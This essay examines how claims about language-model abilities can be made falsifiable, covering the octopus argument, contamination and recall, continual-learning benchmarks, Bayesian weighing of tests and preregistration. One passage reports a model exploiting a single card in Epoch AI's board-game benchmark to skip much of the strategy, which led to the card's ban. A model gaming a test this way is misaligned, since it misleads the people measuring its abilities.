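a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which *e* is an expression and *i* is an intent it can convey. "Open the window!" is an expression, and the wish that somebody open the window is an intent. To understand is to get from *e* to *i*. A learner that sees only the expressions never sees the other half of the pairs, and Bender and Koller hold that no quantity of text makes up for this.

In the story that illustrates the argument, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and telegraph each other through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English and has never seen the islands, but he is very good at spotting statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. Then he cuts the cable and answers A himself.

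The octopus manages the small talk. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for improvements, he has no idea what a coconut or a rope is, so he replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. A may accept this, but only because she reads a meaning into it. Finally, when an angry bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks, the octopus can't help her.

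Bender and Koller put A's question to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" They then wrote a longer prompt in which a survivalist is about to give advice, and printed the first five continuations. The advice in one was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store, and in another to place the sticks over one's head. They had tried other characters and reported that the survivalist gave the best results, so they were not selecting for failures.

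In an appendix, Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 to continue "Three plus five equals". It gave seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM". They had defined an LM, or language model, as any system trained only to predict strings.

Bender and Koller added two more experiments that nobody had run. In one, a model is trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, but not on the results of running them, and then has to predict a program's output. In the other, a model is trained on English text and unrelated photographs, and then has to count the jumping dogs in a picture. Bender and Koller admit that these tests are unfair, but say that is the point, because the unfairness shows what is missing from the training data.

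### Which predictions failed

Evidence against Bender and Koller's arithmetic prediction was published before they presented it at a conference in July 2020. In May, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text yet showed significant arithmetic ability even when the prompt contained no worked examples. *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) later found that GPT-3 added and subtracted perfectly with numbers up to about 1,000. GPT-3 was a pure language model by Bender and Koller's own definition, so the prediction was false as they wrote it.

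The other examples are in dispute. In an exchange on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen said the octopus argument did make falsifiable claims, and that these had "generally all been falsified, quite rapidly". Ryan Greenblatt, who had built the ARC-AGI program search with GPT-4o, thought the argument quite wrong but replied that only the claim about three plus five had been falsified. Gwern, writing partly from memory, placed the octopus in a later paper and recalled it listening in on chess games, which do not appear in the story. A third participant searched that later paper for the octopus, then found the right paper and called its arithmetic claim "pretty wince-inducing in retrospect".

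| What a text-only learner supposedly can't do | Gwern | Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| Complete "Three plus five equals" | False by 2020 | False, though the authors may have meant to add conditions |
| Respond sensibly about the coconut catapult | False, because text models connect easily to images and robots | Undecided, since it depends on what the islanders' notes covered |
| Advise A about the bear | Badly posed, and models answer correctly once told the kind of bear | Undecided, for the same reason |
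| Predict the output of Java code after seeing no inputs or outputs | Might well be false, but needs a precise statement | Probably true and uninteresting |
| Answer questions about photos after separate training on text and photos | Called a different version false | Clearly true and uninteresting |

Greenblatt's doubt about the coconuts and the bear rests on a remark that A and B mostly exchanged "trivial notes". If the octopus had read only gossip, his ignorance would prove little about a model that has read the internet. But Bender and Koller mention that A had also talked about ropes and nails, and they let the octopus listen for as long as he likes. They also put the bear question to GPT-2, which had read far more than gossip, and said its answers were useless because it didn't know what the prompt meant. If that explains the bad advice, good advice from a model trained only to predict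 text would need some other explanation.

Gwern's evidence has gaps too. He points out that the right response to a bear depends on the species, since a person should look big and fight back against one kind but play dead with another. This is a good objection to the example, but if the question has no right answer, no reply can have falsified the prediction. Bender and Koller judged the replies by whether they would help A, but did not say what would count as help.

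On the coconuts, Gwern cites Flamingo, which joined a language model to an image-processing system, and SayCan, which used a language model to direct a robot. Flamingo's developers trained the connecting parts on images paired with text, and Bender and Koller accept that a learner can acquire meaning from text combined with such data. Gwern replies that text-only models already have "plenty of visual grounding hidden in them". This claim of latent ability needs a control like those for reinforcement learning. An experimenter could attach the same image system to a language model with random parameters and give it the same extra training. If the trained language model did much better, it had learned something from text about how words relate to things.

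In the Java example, the sceptics made an awkward exception. When somebody pointed out to Bender and Koller that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, short programs that specify which output a given input should produce, they agreed that a learner could pick up the meaning of Java from these, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. To a language model, unit tests are just more text, so a model that learned from them without being equipped in this way would have learned from form alone. Gwern wanted the sceptics to provide the kind of detail that critics of unhobbling ask of its advocates. Gwern asked whether the experiment excluded comments in the code, whether the model could read English first, and what counted as a language model, so that the sceptics could not explain away the result afterwards.

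### How the thesis outlives its examples

Bender and Koller named an outcome that would count against their main thesis. Researchers had begun to build translation systems from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated pairs. If these systems became as accurate as those trained on pairs, Bender and Koller wrote, this would seem to contradict their conclusion that meaning cannot be learned from form alone. In the next sentence they offered a way to avoid the contradiction by suggesting that accurate translation would then turn out not to require understanding either language.

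The same way out is open for any task. The argument behind each prediction has this form:

1. Training on text alone cannot teach meaning.
2. Nothing can do this task reliably without knowing the meaning.
3. Therefore a model trained on text alone cannot do this task reliably.

When a model does the task, a sceptic can give up line 2 and keep line 1. Duhem's argument allows this, and sometimes line 2 really is the mistake, as pocket calculators suggest in the case of addition. By Popper's rule, we should judge the change by the predictions that follow from it. If the sceptic gives up line 2 for addition, then for translation, then for advice about bears, line 1 has fewer consequences each time and gains no new ones.

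Bender and Koller also predict that a text-only system "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". Passing tests cannot refute this prediction, because a more sensitive test may always exist. The prediction has the same form as the advocate's claim that a better prompt must exist.

A sceptic can fairly keep the thesis about text by holding it as a claim about what understanding is, in which case arithmetic scores don't bear on it. Bender and Koller defined meaning as a link to something outside language before they discussed any results, so a defender who still uses that definition isn't redefining meaning to avoid later results. The philosopher John Searle argued in a similar way in 1980. He imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following rule books so well that outsiders think he understands. Searle concluded that no understanding takes place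 in the room, however good the answers.

But Bender and Koller went further than Searle by claiming that tests would expose the text-only system. A sceptic who falls back on Searle's position gives up that claim, and can no longer count a model's blunders as support. Gary Smith did use blunders as support. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on Gelman's blog, describes how he asked GPT-3 four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes. The responses were yes, a question about whether he had a TV, no, and yes again. Smith wrote that such algorithms "literally do not know what any of the words in the question mean". Anyone who accepts wrong answers as evidence for that claim should also accept right answers as evidence against it.

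So sceptics can fairly drop the arithmetic example if they say openly that the thesis no longer predicts what models will fail to do. If they keep predicting failures from it, dropping the example is an ad hoc rescue. Bender was still presenting the thesis in 2023, in Bender and Koller's slides for a university course. Teachers don't always cover the objections to the argument, and *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (2024) provides classroom material on them because many students know the argument but have probably not analysed it critically.

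The claim covers only "pure" language models, which just predict strings, so the successes of today's chatbots, which have had a great deal of post-training, don't contradict it. This definition was in the paper from the start and wasn't added later to protect the claim. But it also means that the claim reveals little about the products people use. Margaret Mitchell, who with Bender and others wrote the 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots", has made a similar distinction and says that whole AI systems are not parrots.

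*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a LessWrong post, distinguishes at least seven claims made under the "stochastic parrot" label. According to the post, the claim that models merely chain words together by their frequencies has been refuted. The claim that their skill will collapse on unfamiliar problems is testable and looks weaker than it did. No engineering result could refute the claim that reasoning requires being answerable to other people. The problem arises when a critic loses on one claim and moves to another without saying so. One commenter makes the same complaint and gives "three plus five" as a favourite example.

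### "It was in the training data"

When a model succeeds at a task, sceptics most often reply that it had seen the answer and remembered it, and they are often right. The 2021 study of GPT-3 found that the model could add 12345678 and 87654321 to get 99999999. It gave the same answer for 12345678 plus 8765432, which is 21111110. The researchers guessed that the first sum appears often on the internet and the second rarely.

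*Line Goes Up?* (Fodor 2025) gives a larger example from SciEval, a set of science questions. GPT-4 got 65 percent right on publicly available physics questions and 26 percent on newly generated ones. A drop of that size is independent evidence of recall, because GPT-4 could have scored as well on the new questions.

Fodor then considers FrontierMath, a set of new mathematics problems whose writers kept them private, so models could hardly have recalled the answers. He says models might still succeed through "complex but superficial heuristics for guessing the answers", because the answers are numbers and nobody marks the reasoning. His suspicion can be tested by reading the reasoning, as Wen and colleagues had a model do for AIME. But if sound reasoning could also be a superficial heuristic, no result on new problems would count against him. Scores on FrontierMath have risen steeply since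 he wrote, so sceptics need to say whether they would call sound reasoning a superficial heuristic.

### Secrecy protects both sides

The mathematician Elchanan Mossel (2026), in *The Refutability Gap*, applies Popper's standard to claims that language models reason or make discoveries. He argues that such claims can't currently be refuted, for several reasons. Companies keep their training data private, so outsiders can't check whether a result is new. They also keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat an experiment. Reports usually leave out failed attempts and the conversation with the model, which would show how much the scientists contributed. And no one knows what the same people would have achieved with the same resources but no AI.

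Mossel's strongest example is a project in which Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao applied AlphaEvolve, an agent that uses a language model to evolve programs, to 67 research problems. Mossel praises the choice of problems and the time limit. But many of the problems had known solutions or partial results in the literature, and without a searchable training set he sees no way to tell a new solution from a retrieved one. His other examples are less apt because AlphaTensor, which found ways to multiply matrices, and GNoME, which proposed new crystals, are not language models. The objection that ordinary search could find some of AlphaTensor's results also does not show that AlphaTensor remembered them.

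Mossel proposes that nobody should accept an AI discovery as scientifically valid unless four things are public:

- the code that trained the model
- the full training data, indexed so that people can search it
- the model's architecture and parameters
- the complete log of prompts and responses that led to the discovery

The list does not fully address his own complaints. A log of what led to the discovery could still omit failed attempts, and nothing on the list provides the comparison with people working without AI.

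The secrecy Mossel describes also makes the recall explanation hard to refute. If nobody can search the training data, nobody can show that an answer was absent from it, so a sceptic can attribute any success to recall. Mossel also says that a discovery might be in the data in another wording or language, where a search would miss it. He seems not to notice that, in that case, even a company that met all four of his demands could not refute the charge of recall.

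OpenAI's researchers had this problem with GPT-3. They searched its training data for the three-digit sums in their test, written in two formats, and found very few. They could do this only because they had the data, and they would have missed sums written any other way. For puzzles such as unscrambling words, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* says only that the examples were unlikely to be in the data, and that the researchers could not be certain.

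### Testing recall now

Researchers don't need access to companies' training data to test whether a language model can do more than recall. In *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023), researchers trained a small model from scratch, so they knew everything it had seen. They generated all 16,384 binary addition problems of a fixed size, trained the model on 12,288 of them and tested it on the other 4,096. As a control, they trained it on the same sums with random answers, which it could learn only by memorising. With the real answers, it learned to solve sums it had not seen. It could not have recalled those answers, and nobody had told it what the symbols stood for.

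Some developers of larger models publish the training text. The Allen Institute for AI does so for its OLMo models, and has released a tool that finds passages in that text matching a model's answer word for word. A sceptic can use the tool to look for the source of a particular answer. But it misses paraphrases, and open models are usually weaker than the best private ones.

Problems written after training ended can be used to test private models too. The examiner has to keep testing the same version of the model, because later versions may have been trained on the problems. This is easy if the model's parameters can be downloaded. The new problems also have to be as hard as the old ones, or a drop in scores might only reflect a difference in difficulty. They can still resemble old problems in form, and Fodor cites an estimate that familiarity with kinds of task added about 20 points to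 GPT-3 models' scores on older tests.

Mossel accepts this sort of evidence when it favours recall. He reports that changing the names or numbers in school maths problems made models' scores collapse, and calls this strong evidence that they retrieve answers rather than reason. That experiment did not require the training data. By the same reasoning, a score that holds steady after such changes is evidence against retrieval.

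### Who can be refuted by what

Gwern once summed up the advocates' position on ability as "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". The advocates are making an existential claim, while a sceptic who flatly denies the ability is making a universal one.

When the dispute is about recall, the sceptic's claim is harder to refute than the advocate's. An advocate who says that a proof is new is claiming that no document in the training data contains it, so one such document would refute her. A sceptic who says that the model remembered the proof is claiming that such a document exists, but if a search fails to find it, he can still suppose that it is phrased differently. Mossel is therefore too strict when he treats claims of novelty as irrefutable. They are hard to check when the training data is secret, but even then, finding the same proof in an older publication would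 at least seriously weaken them.

Neither side has an excuse for making an untestable claim, because each can state a narrower one. An advocate of latent ability can name a model, a task and a number of attempts. A sceptic who suspects recall can predict that the model will score at least 15 points lower on equally difficult problems written after its training ended, and accept that recall is not the explanation if the gap does not appear.

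## Long-term memory and what a testable prediction would state

In the dispute over whether language models can learn on the job, both sides can still state such narrower claims before the results arrive. An employee who gets a correction on Monday can act on it on Friday and build on it for years, but a language model's parameters stay fixed after its developer releases it. When a chatbot seems to remember a user, it is drawing on notes in a separate database. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this to the film *Memento*, whose hero can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Researchers call the missing ability *continual learning*. Some writers think engineers will remove this constraint as they removed earlier ones, and others think it is a basic limit of today's models.

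### Can notes replace experience?

Aschenbrenner put long-term memory first on his list of remaining constraints. In Situational Awareness he suggested giving the model a very long context holding what a new employee would absorb in the first month. As evidence that this could work, he cited Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which learned a language that isn't on the internet from a dictionary and grammar materials in its prompt. A LessWrong post, *When Memories Get Good*, claims more generally that context and stored memories can substitute for changing a model's parameters "for most practical purposes".

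Another LessWrong note, *A null hypothesis for explaining LLM pathologies*, which appears in Jacob Pfau's shortform feed and is evidently his, suggests why models fail in silly ways. Nearly everyone who writes text can see well, use tools and remember last week, so a model that learned from text behaves as if it could too. Pfau compares the model to colour-blind people who don't find out for years, until they take a test for it. He expects developers to fix such problems one skill at a time. He thought that Gemini 3, Google's model from late 2025, had mostly overcome its problem with images but not its problem with memory across sessions. He therefore considers silly failures "only very weak evidence" that the whole approach has failed.

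The comparison with colour blindness explains overconfidence better than it explains missing ability. A colour-blind person who has taken the test knows about the condition but still can't tell red from green. Similarly, training a model to recognise that it has no memory of last week would stop it from claiming to remember, but wouldn't give it the memory.

In a June 2025 post for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel argued that the problem is more fundamental. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and rated them five out of ten. His main complaint was that they didn't improve. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and writing instructions for the next, who then has to play Charlie Parker without practice. Nobody would learn to play that way, however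 good the instructions were.

Patel also gives evidence for the other side. When he writes an essay with a model, its suggestions are bad for about four paragraphs. He rewrites each paragraph and tells the model what was wrong, and after that it can start to make good suggestions. So the model learns his taste within a session and loses it when the session ends. He says that condensing a long session into a summary doesn't solve the problem, because the summary leaves things out. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, would undo an improvement that he and the agent had worked out together, because the summary had dropped the reason for it.

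Both sides can accept that a model learns from a conversation while that conversation is in its context. They disagree about whether what it learned survives being turned into notes. An experimenter could test this by giving one model the same sequence of tasks with no history, with its own notes, and with the full record of its earlier work. If the notes help as much as the full record, memory is the removable constraint that Aschenbrenner described. If the full record helps and the notes don't, Patel is right about summaries. If neither helps, the model's problem is learning itself.

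Ryan Greenblatt, who built the ARC-AGI program search with GPT-4o, replied to Patel that models and people differ in degree. People notice when something went well or badly and adjust, and reinforcement learning could let a model do the same. Models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples for each lesson, but he thought they were improving at both. He also doubted that memory was the main problem in most useful work, because agents in mid-2025 couldn't match a programmer who had three hours, which is too short a time for on-the-job experience to matter much.

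His last point gives a way to tell the explanations apart. If a lack of long-term memory is holding a model back, the model should do about as well as a newcomer on the first day and fall behind as the newcomer gains experience. A model that is already behind on the first day has some other problem.

### What memory tests measured in 2026

In many tests of memory, the model receives a log of past conversations and answers questions about it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that such tests measure access to a history and usually can't show that the agent learned anything during the test. Showing that an agent learned requires feedback that improves its later behaviour, and a matched comparison with an agent that had no such experience.

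*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) builds that comparison into its score. It contains sequences of related problems in six fields, including programming, sales forecasting and the spread of disease. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews whose table and column names are deliberately obscure. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and it scores higher the fewer it uses. An agent that remembers what the names mean needs fewer queries over time. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent learned becomes wrong.

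Each system takes the problems twice, once keeping its history and once starting fresh every time. With *s* as the average score with history, *b* the average without it and *m* the maximum, the gain is

(*s* − *b*) / (*m* − *b*).

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without its history and 55 with it has a gain of 25 percent, because it gained 15 of the 60 points it could have gained.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had about the best gain, 25.4 percent, when it kept the whole history in its context. When the same model had to maintain its own notepad instead, its gain was 18.2 percent. Even after learning, the notepad version scored only slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with no history. ACE, a system that maintains a "playbook" of lessons, cost the most to run, at $62.80, and had a gain of 8.6 percent.

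Keeping the whole history is close to the add-on that Aschenbrenner proposed, so this fairly tests his suggestion, at least over short sequences. It achieved a quarter of the possible improvement. Asawa and colleagues found that agents held on to early mistaken beliefs after feedback had contradicted them, and gave too much weight to recent problems. Better storage would not fix either fault. The gain somewhat understates how well the models did, because for many of these tasks nobody knows how well the best possible learner would do.

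The notepad result favours Patel's view of summaries, but another result counts against it. Claude Code keeps one long conversation for each task and condenses it automatically as it grows. On Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 has a gain of 0.241, the same as the plain full history, though some of its conversations may have been short enough to need little condensing.

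Models can also learn less from experience than they appear to. *AhaBench* (2026) includes puzzles in which a model asks questions to uncover a hidden story. After seeing solved examples, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 12.57 points higher on new stories without hints. But every model lost much of the gain it had shown with hints, mostly because it could no longer explain the story completely.

The most instructive record comes from Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, in which models play the opening days of a little-known wilderness board game ten times. Only the last two attempts count. Models can score up to 21 objectives and may keep a folder of notes. To measure learning, Epoch AI also gives each model a run with only two attempts and tells it to score as high as it can from the start. The difference between the two results is the model's learning score.

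In July 2026 the learning scores were negative or too small to distinguish from zero. By October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached five more objectives with ten attempts than with two, in one version of the experiment, and other leading models reached two or three more. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now plays better on average than the median person Epoch AI paid to learn the game under similar conditions.

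The July models also had a folder for notes, which weakens the case that this improvement came from removing a constraint. They took poor notes, and Epoch AI reports that more capable models take better ones. The improvement came with new models and new training, so it doesn't show that the July models could have learned the game. It fits better with the view of Nathan Lambert, a researcher quoted by Transformer, who expected that scaling up existing systems would produce something indistinguishable from human learning without a special method.

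There is still a case that the July models have latent ability. Generality Labs, which audited the test for Epoch AI, found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. It concluded that the test "frustrates and weakens itself through under-eliciting", meaning that the setup kept models from showing what they could do. It wanted Epoch AI to make the models reorganise their notes regularly, but Epoch AI declined because it wants to measure whether a model does this unprompted. Somebody else could make the July models reorganise their notes regularly and see whether their learning scores rise.

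Anyone who makes a testable prediction about long-term memory will have to fix the other settings first. Epoch AI's harness condenses a model's context once it reaches a set size. Changing that size in August raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points and lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9. Thirteen points is nearly three objectives, about as much as most leading models gained from eight practice attempts.

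Some researchers would rather update a model's parameters while it works. The usual obstacle is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training overwrites what a network already knew. Google's Nested Learning, from November 2025, lets some parts of a network change quickly while others hold steady. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that it was no breakthrough and probably just made the model "forget a little bit less". In October 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, Google researchers described a follow-up in which the model periodically stops taking input and moves what it has recently learned into new parameters. The model then learned a series of unfamiliar languages with almost no loss of the earlier ones. Retaining languages and facts is necessary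 for learning a job, but it is still short of learning, for example, how a particular office wants its invoices done. If the method reaches that point, critics can also ask whether it has removed a constraint from an existing model or built a different one.

### Putting the claim in writing

The October results would have been better evidence for one side or the other if somebody had made a prediction in June. Holtzman and Tan (2025) make a related demand in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*. They separate prompt engineering, which looks for whatever wording works, from prompt science, which must make falsifiable claims, for example that adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt improves accuracy on maths tests.

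That is falsifiable, but it doesn't name a model or say how large the improvement has to be, so a gain of half a point on one test might satisfy it. The range of tasks matters as well. Holtzman and Tan recall that GPT-4 could decode messages in a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with one a fixed distance along the alphabet, but had trouble encoding them. A claim that GPT-4 "can do shift ciphers", based on the decoding alone, would have been too broad.

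A testable prediction about long-term memory must state eight things. The table gives a complete example, in which the model, the company and all the numbers are invented.

| Part of the commitment | Invented example |
|---|---|
| The constraint | Model M does badly on a company's customer-support tickets because it can't keep what it learns about the company from one ticket to the next. |
| The add-on | A folder of notes that M writes after each ticket and reads before the next. M's parameters don't change. |
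| The tasks | 280 tickets from a company whose records M has never seen. M learns from the first 200, and the last 80 count. There are five runs with the tickets in different orders. |
| The predicted gain | 25 points on the tickets that count, and probably between 15 and 35. A gain below 15 is a failure. |
| The effort and cost | Two engineers, four weeks and $20,000. They may adjust the note-taking instructions only on another company's tickets. |
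| The date | Results in public by 31 March 2027. |
| The control | M without notes, M with notes about a different company, and ten people new to the job. |
| What the advocate gives up | The claim that lack of memory is the main reason M does badly at this kind of work. |

If M does better with notes only because having the folder prompts it to be careful, notes about the wrong company would help just as much. The control group of ten newcomers shows whether there is anything to learn. If they don't improve over 200 tickets either, the test is void, and both sides have to agree to that beforehand.

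The threshold of 15 points leaves room for chance. Five runs of 80 tickets give 400 scored answers for each version of M. If M gets 40 percent right without notes and 65 percent with them, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.40 × 0.60/400 + 0.65 × 0.35/400) ≈ 0.034,

or 3.4 points. A true gain of 25 would then show up as less than 15 fewer than once in 500 tries. The real risk is higher, because a mistaken note early in a run can spoil many later answers, which the formula treats as independent. The engineers could estimate the extra variation from the other company's tickets before they settle the threshold.

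A single threshold also settles how to count intermediate results. "Situational Awareness" leaves this open for its remote worker, so people could disagree about any result between clear success and clear failure. Here, a gain of 14 points counts as a failure, even though a company might gladly pay for it.

Before the test, sceptics should also sign a statement of what result would refute their claim. A sceptic who shares Patel's view could agree that a gain of 15 points or more would refute the claim that text notes can't carry over what a model learns in customer support. He could still doubt that notes would work for editing video or playing the saxophone, where less of the skill can be put into words. If the test succeeded and he then said customer support was always the easy case, the advocate could point to the signed statement.

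### What a success or a failure is worth

How far a result should move anyone depends on how likely it was under each view. Bayes' rule puts it this way:

odds after the test = odds before the test × (chance of this result if the ability is latent) / (chance of this result if it is not).

Suppose someone starts at even odds that Model M has the latent ability to improve at the job once it can keep what it learns. She thinks the gain is 80 percent likely to appear if M has the ability and 20 percent likely if it doesn't, perhaps because the notes might help in some way unrelated to learning. If the gain appears, she multiplies her odds by 80/20 and gets 4 to 1, or 80 percent. If it doesn't, she multiplies them by 20/80 and gets 1 to 4, or 20 percent.

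Suppose the advocate has said only that better memory will help at some point. He hasn't specified an add-on or a task, so any particular test gives only weak evidence of whether he is right. For example, the test might have a 30 percent chance of success if he is right and a 20 percent chance if he is wrong.

| Claim | Chance of success if the ability is latent | Chance of success if it is not | Belief after success | Belief after failure |
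|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Vague | 30% | 20% | 60% | 47% |

A failed test barely lowers belief in the vague claim, which makes the claim comfortable to hold, but a successful test doesn't raise belief much either. This is usually true of claims that lose little from failure, because a consistent reasoner's expected gain in belief from a test must equal the expected loss. For example, suppose someone gives the vague test a 25 percent chance of success and a 75 percent chance of failure. If success would add 10 points to her belief, failure must subtract about 3.3.

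The exception is a success that would be almost impossible without the ability. If M had a 20 percent chance of solving a problem with the ability and a 0.1 percent chance without it, a failure would lower her belief only from 50 to 44 percent, but a success would raise it above 99. This is why GPT-4o's rare correct programs on ARC-AGI were good evidence.

In these terms, a failure is what Pfau calls "only very weak evidence" when it is nearly as likely with the ability as without it, as in the second row of the table. But weak evidence adds up, and after ten independent failures of the vague kind, her odds would be (70/80)¹⁰ to 1, a probability of about 21 percent.

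An advocate can fairly reply that the failures are not independent. If the model failed ten times because it had no memory, the ten failures are little more evidence than one would be. But this explanation implies that giving the model a memory should turn many of those failures into successes at once, which would not follow from ten unrelated excuses.

### Forecasts, registered plans and safety margins

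People who argue about AI already do some of this. Patel put dates on two forecasts and said he would take an even bet on each. The first was that by 2028 an AI would do the taxes for his small business from start to finish, including chasing receipts and emailing people for invoices, as well as a competent general manager could in a week. The second was that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person in any white-collar work. The tax forecast is much easier to judge because an accountant could check the return. The second uses words like "organically" and "seamlessly", and someone could say it hadn't happened by pointing to a single kind of white-collar work in which models lag.

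In December 2025 he added, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, that AI companies would probably release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning. He wrote that this would be progress, but that human-level learning might take another 5 to 10 years. The forecast is useful because he said in advance that announcing a product under that name would not meet his standard, so he can't be accused of raising it afterwards.

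Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, made the opposing forecast that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. That deadline is close, but he didn't say who has to be satisfied, so he could claim success and Patel could deny it based on the same evidence, such as the five extra objectives in Earthborne Rangers.

An author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, replied to Patel's post with a 50 percent chance of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028. People who track forecasts often grade them with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 50 percent forecast scores 0.25 either way, so it can't show which forecaster was more accurate unless Patel also gives a probability for the same date. Suppose he gave 20 percent.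 He would score 0.64 if it happened by then, worse than 0.25, and 0.04 if it didn't, which is better.

Even if the earlier date clearly proved correct, that would be weak evidence about latent ability. The commenter expects AI systems to become superhuman programmers first and then speed up research until somebody invents a better way of learning. Because this forecast relies on new inventions, it could come true even if today's models have no hidden ability to learn on the job.

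Scientists guard against changing their predictions later by *preregistration*, publishing the hypothesis and the method of analysis before collecting the data. Lencevicius preregistered his experiment on ARC-AGI-3 harnesses. Epoch AI applied the idea to the people in its board-game experiment by requiring anyone who wanted to stop before the tenth attempt to announce that the next two would be the ones that counted.

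Epoch AI also shows how to change a test openly. After GPT-6 Astra's score jumped in September 2026, Epoch AI found that the model was exploiting one card that let it skip much of the game's strategy, and banned the card. The best human player had used the same card. Banning it after a surprisingly good result looks like moving the goalposts, and Epoch AI calls the ban an unfortunate retroactive change. But it dated the change, explained it, and checked that several other leading models scored about the same without the card. It also plans to run new models with and without the card. The hypothetical commitment about Model M would need a similar rule for repairing a faulty test.

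Companies make a related forecast when they decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. The model may fail to help someone build a weapon in a test, but users may later find a better prompt or harness that lets it. A careful company therefore leaves a margin between the abilities it measures and those it would consider dangerous. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, planned tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computation, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. It aimed for a margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

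Anthropic chose a sixfold margin mainly so that training could continue while it ran the tests. Several of the compute-equivalent gains that Davidson and colleagues collected were larger than sixfold, so the margin would not have covered them. The margin is a falsifiable unhobbling claim, because an add-on worth more than sixfold would prove it false.

The company takes the sceptic's side here, because it claims that no add-on within reach will make the model dangerous. Its failed attempts to bring out a dangerous ability support that claim only to the extent that its search method is reliable. Testers can check the method on models they know have the ability.

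### Objections to asking for commitments

An advocate could predict that notes will improve a model's score by two points and announce a success when they do. Writing down the sceptic's probability as well shows how weak this evidence is. Suppose the two-point gain is 90 percent likely if the ability is latent and 80 percent likely if it isn't. A success then raises belief that the ability is latent from 50 percent to only 53, while a failure would lower it to 33, so the advocate has risked much more than they could gain. Such a trivial prediction only persuades an audience that never asks what the other side expected. Lakatos's requirement that a rival programme should reject the prediction would also rule out this one, since the sceptic expects the gain too.

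He could also set the effort so low that nobody would take a failure seriously, or so high that nobody will ever run the test. Letting a sceptic approve the budget, and having both sides agree on who will do the work, removes most of the temptation, but the two sides may still honestly disagree about how much effort is enough. The engineers in the invented example have four weeks, and a critic of Epoch AI's notes setup might well want four months.

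The add-on that works may also be one that nobody has thought of. Holtzman and Tan point out that researchers discovered chain of thought by trying things, not by predicting it from theory. Someone who committed in 2021 to a list of add-ons for school maths would probably have left it out and failed the test, despite being right about the models. This is a real drawback, but an advocate who fails the test has to give up only the claim about notes, Model M and customer support. He can still believe that some other add-on will work, and the calculation leaves him at 20 percent rather than zero. When he finds that add-on, he can write a new commitment for it. But he can't present the second prediction as if the first had never been made, since Lakatos judged research programmes by the whole series.

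The strongest objection is that research needs patience. Holtzman and Tan defend exploratory prompting, in which people probe a model without a hypothesis, because people discovered most of what language models can do that way. Early versions of good ideas usually fail. If every failed trial counted against the idea, researchers would abandon some of the best ideas in the first month, or stop reporting their failures.

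Researchers can allow time for exploration and still run a real test if they decide in advance when scoring will start. Epoch AI gives the models eight attempts to explore the board game before the two that it scores, and tells them so at the start. An advocate of unhobbling could explore for as long as he likes on the same terms, but he should commit to a testable prediction when he asks other people to act on his claim, for instance by investing in a company or changing a law.
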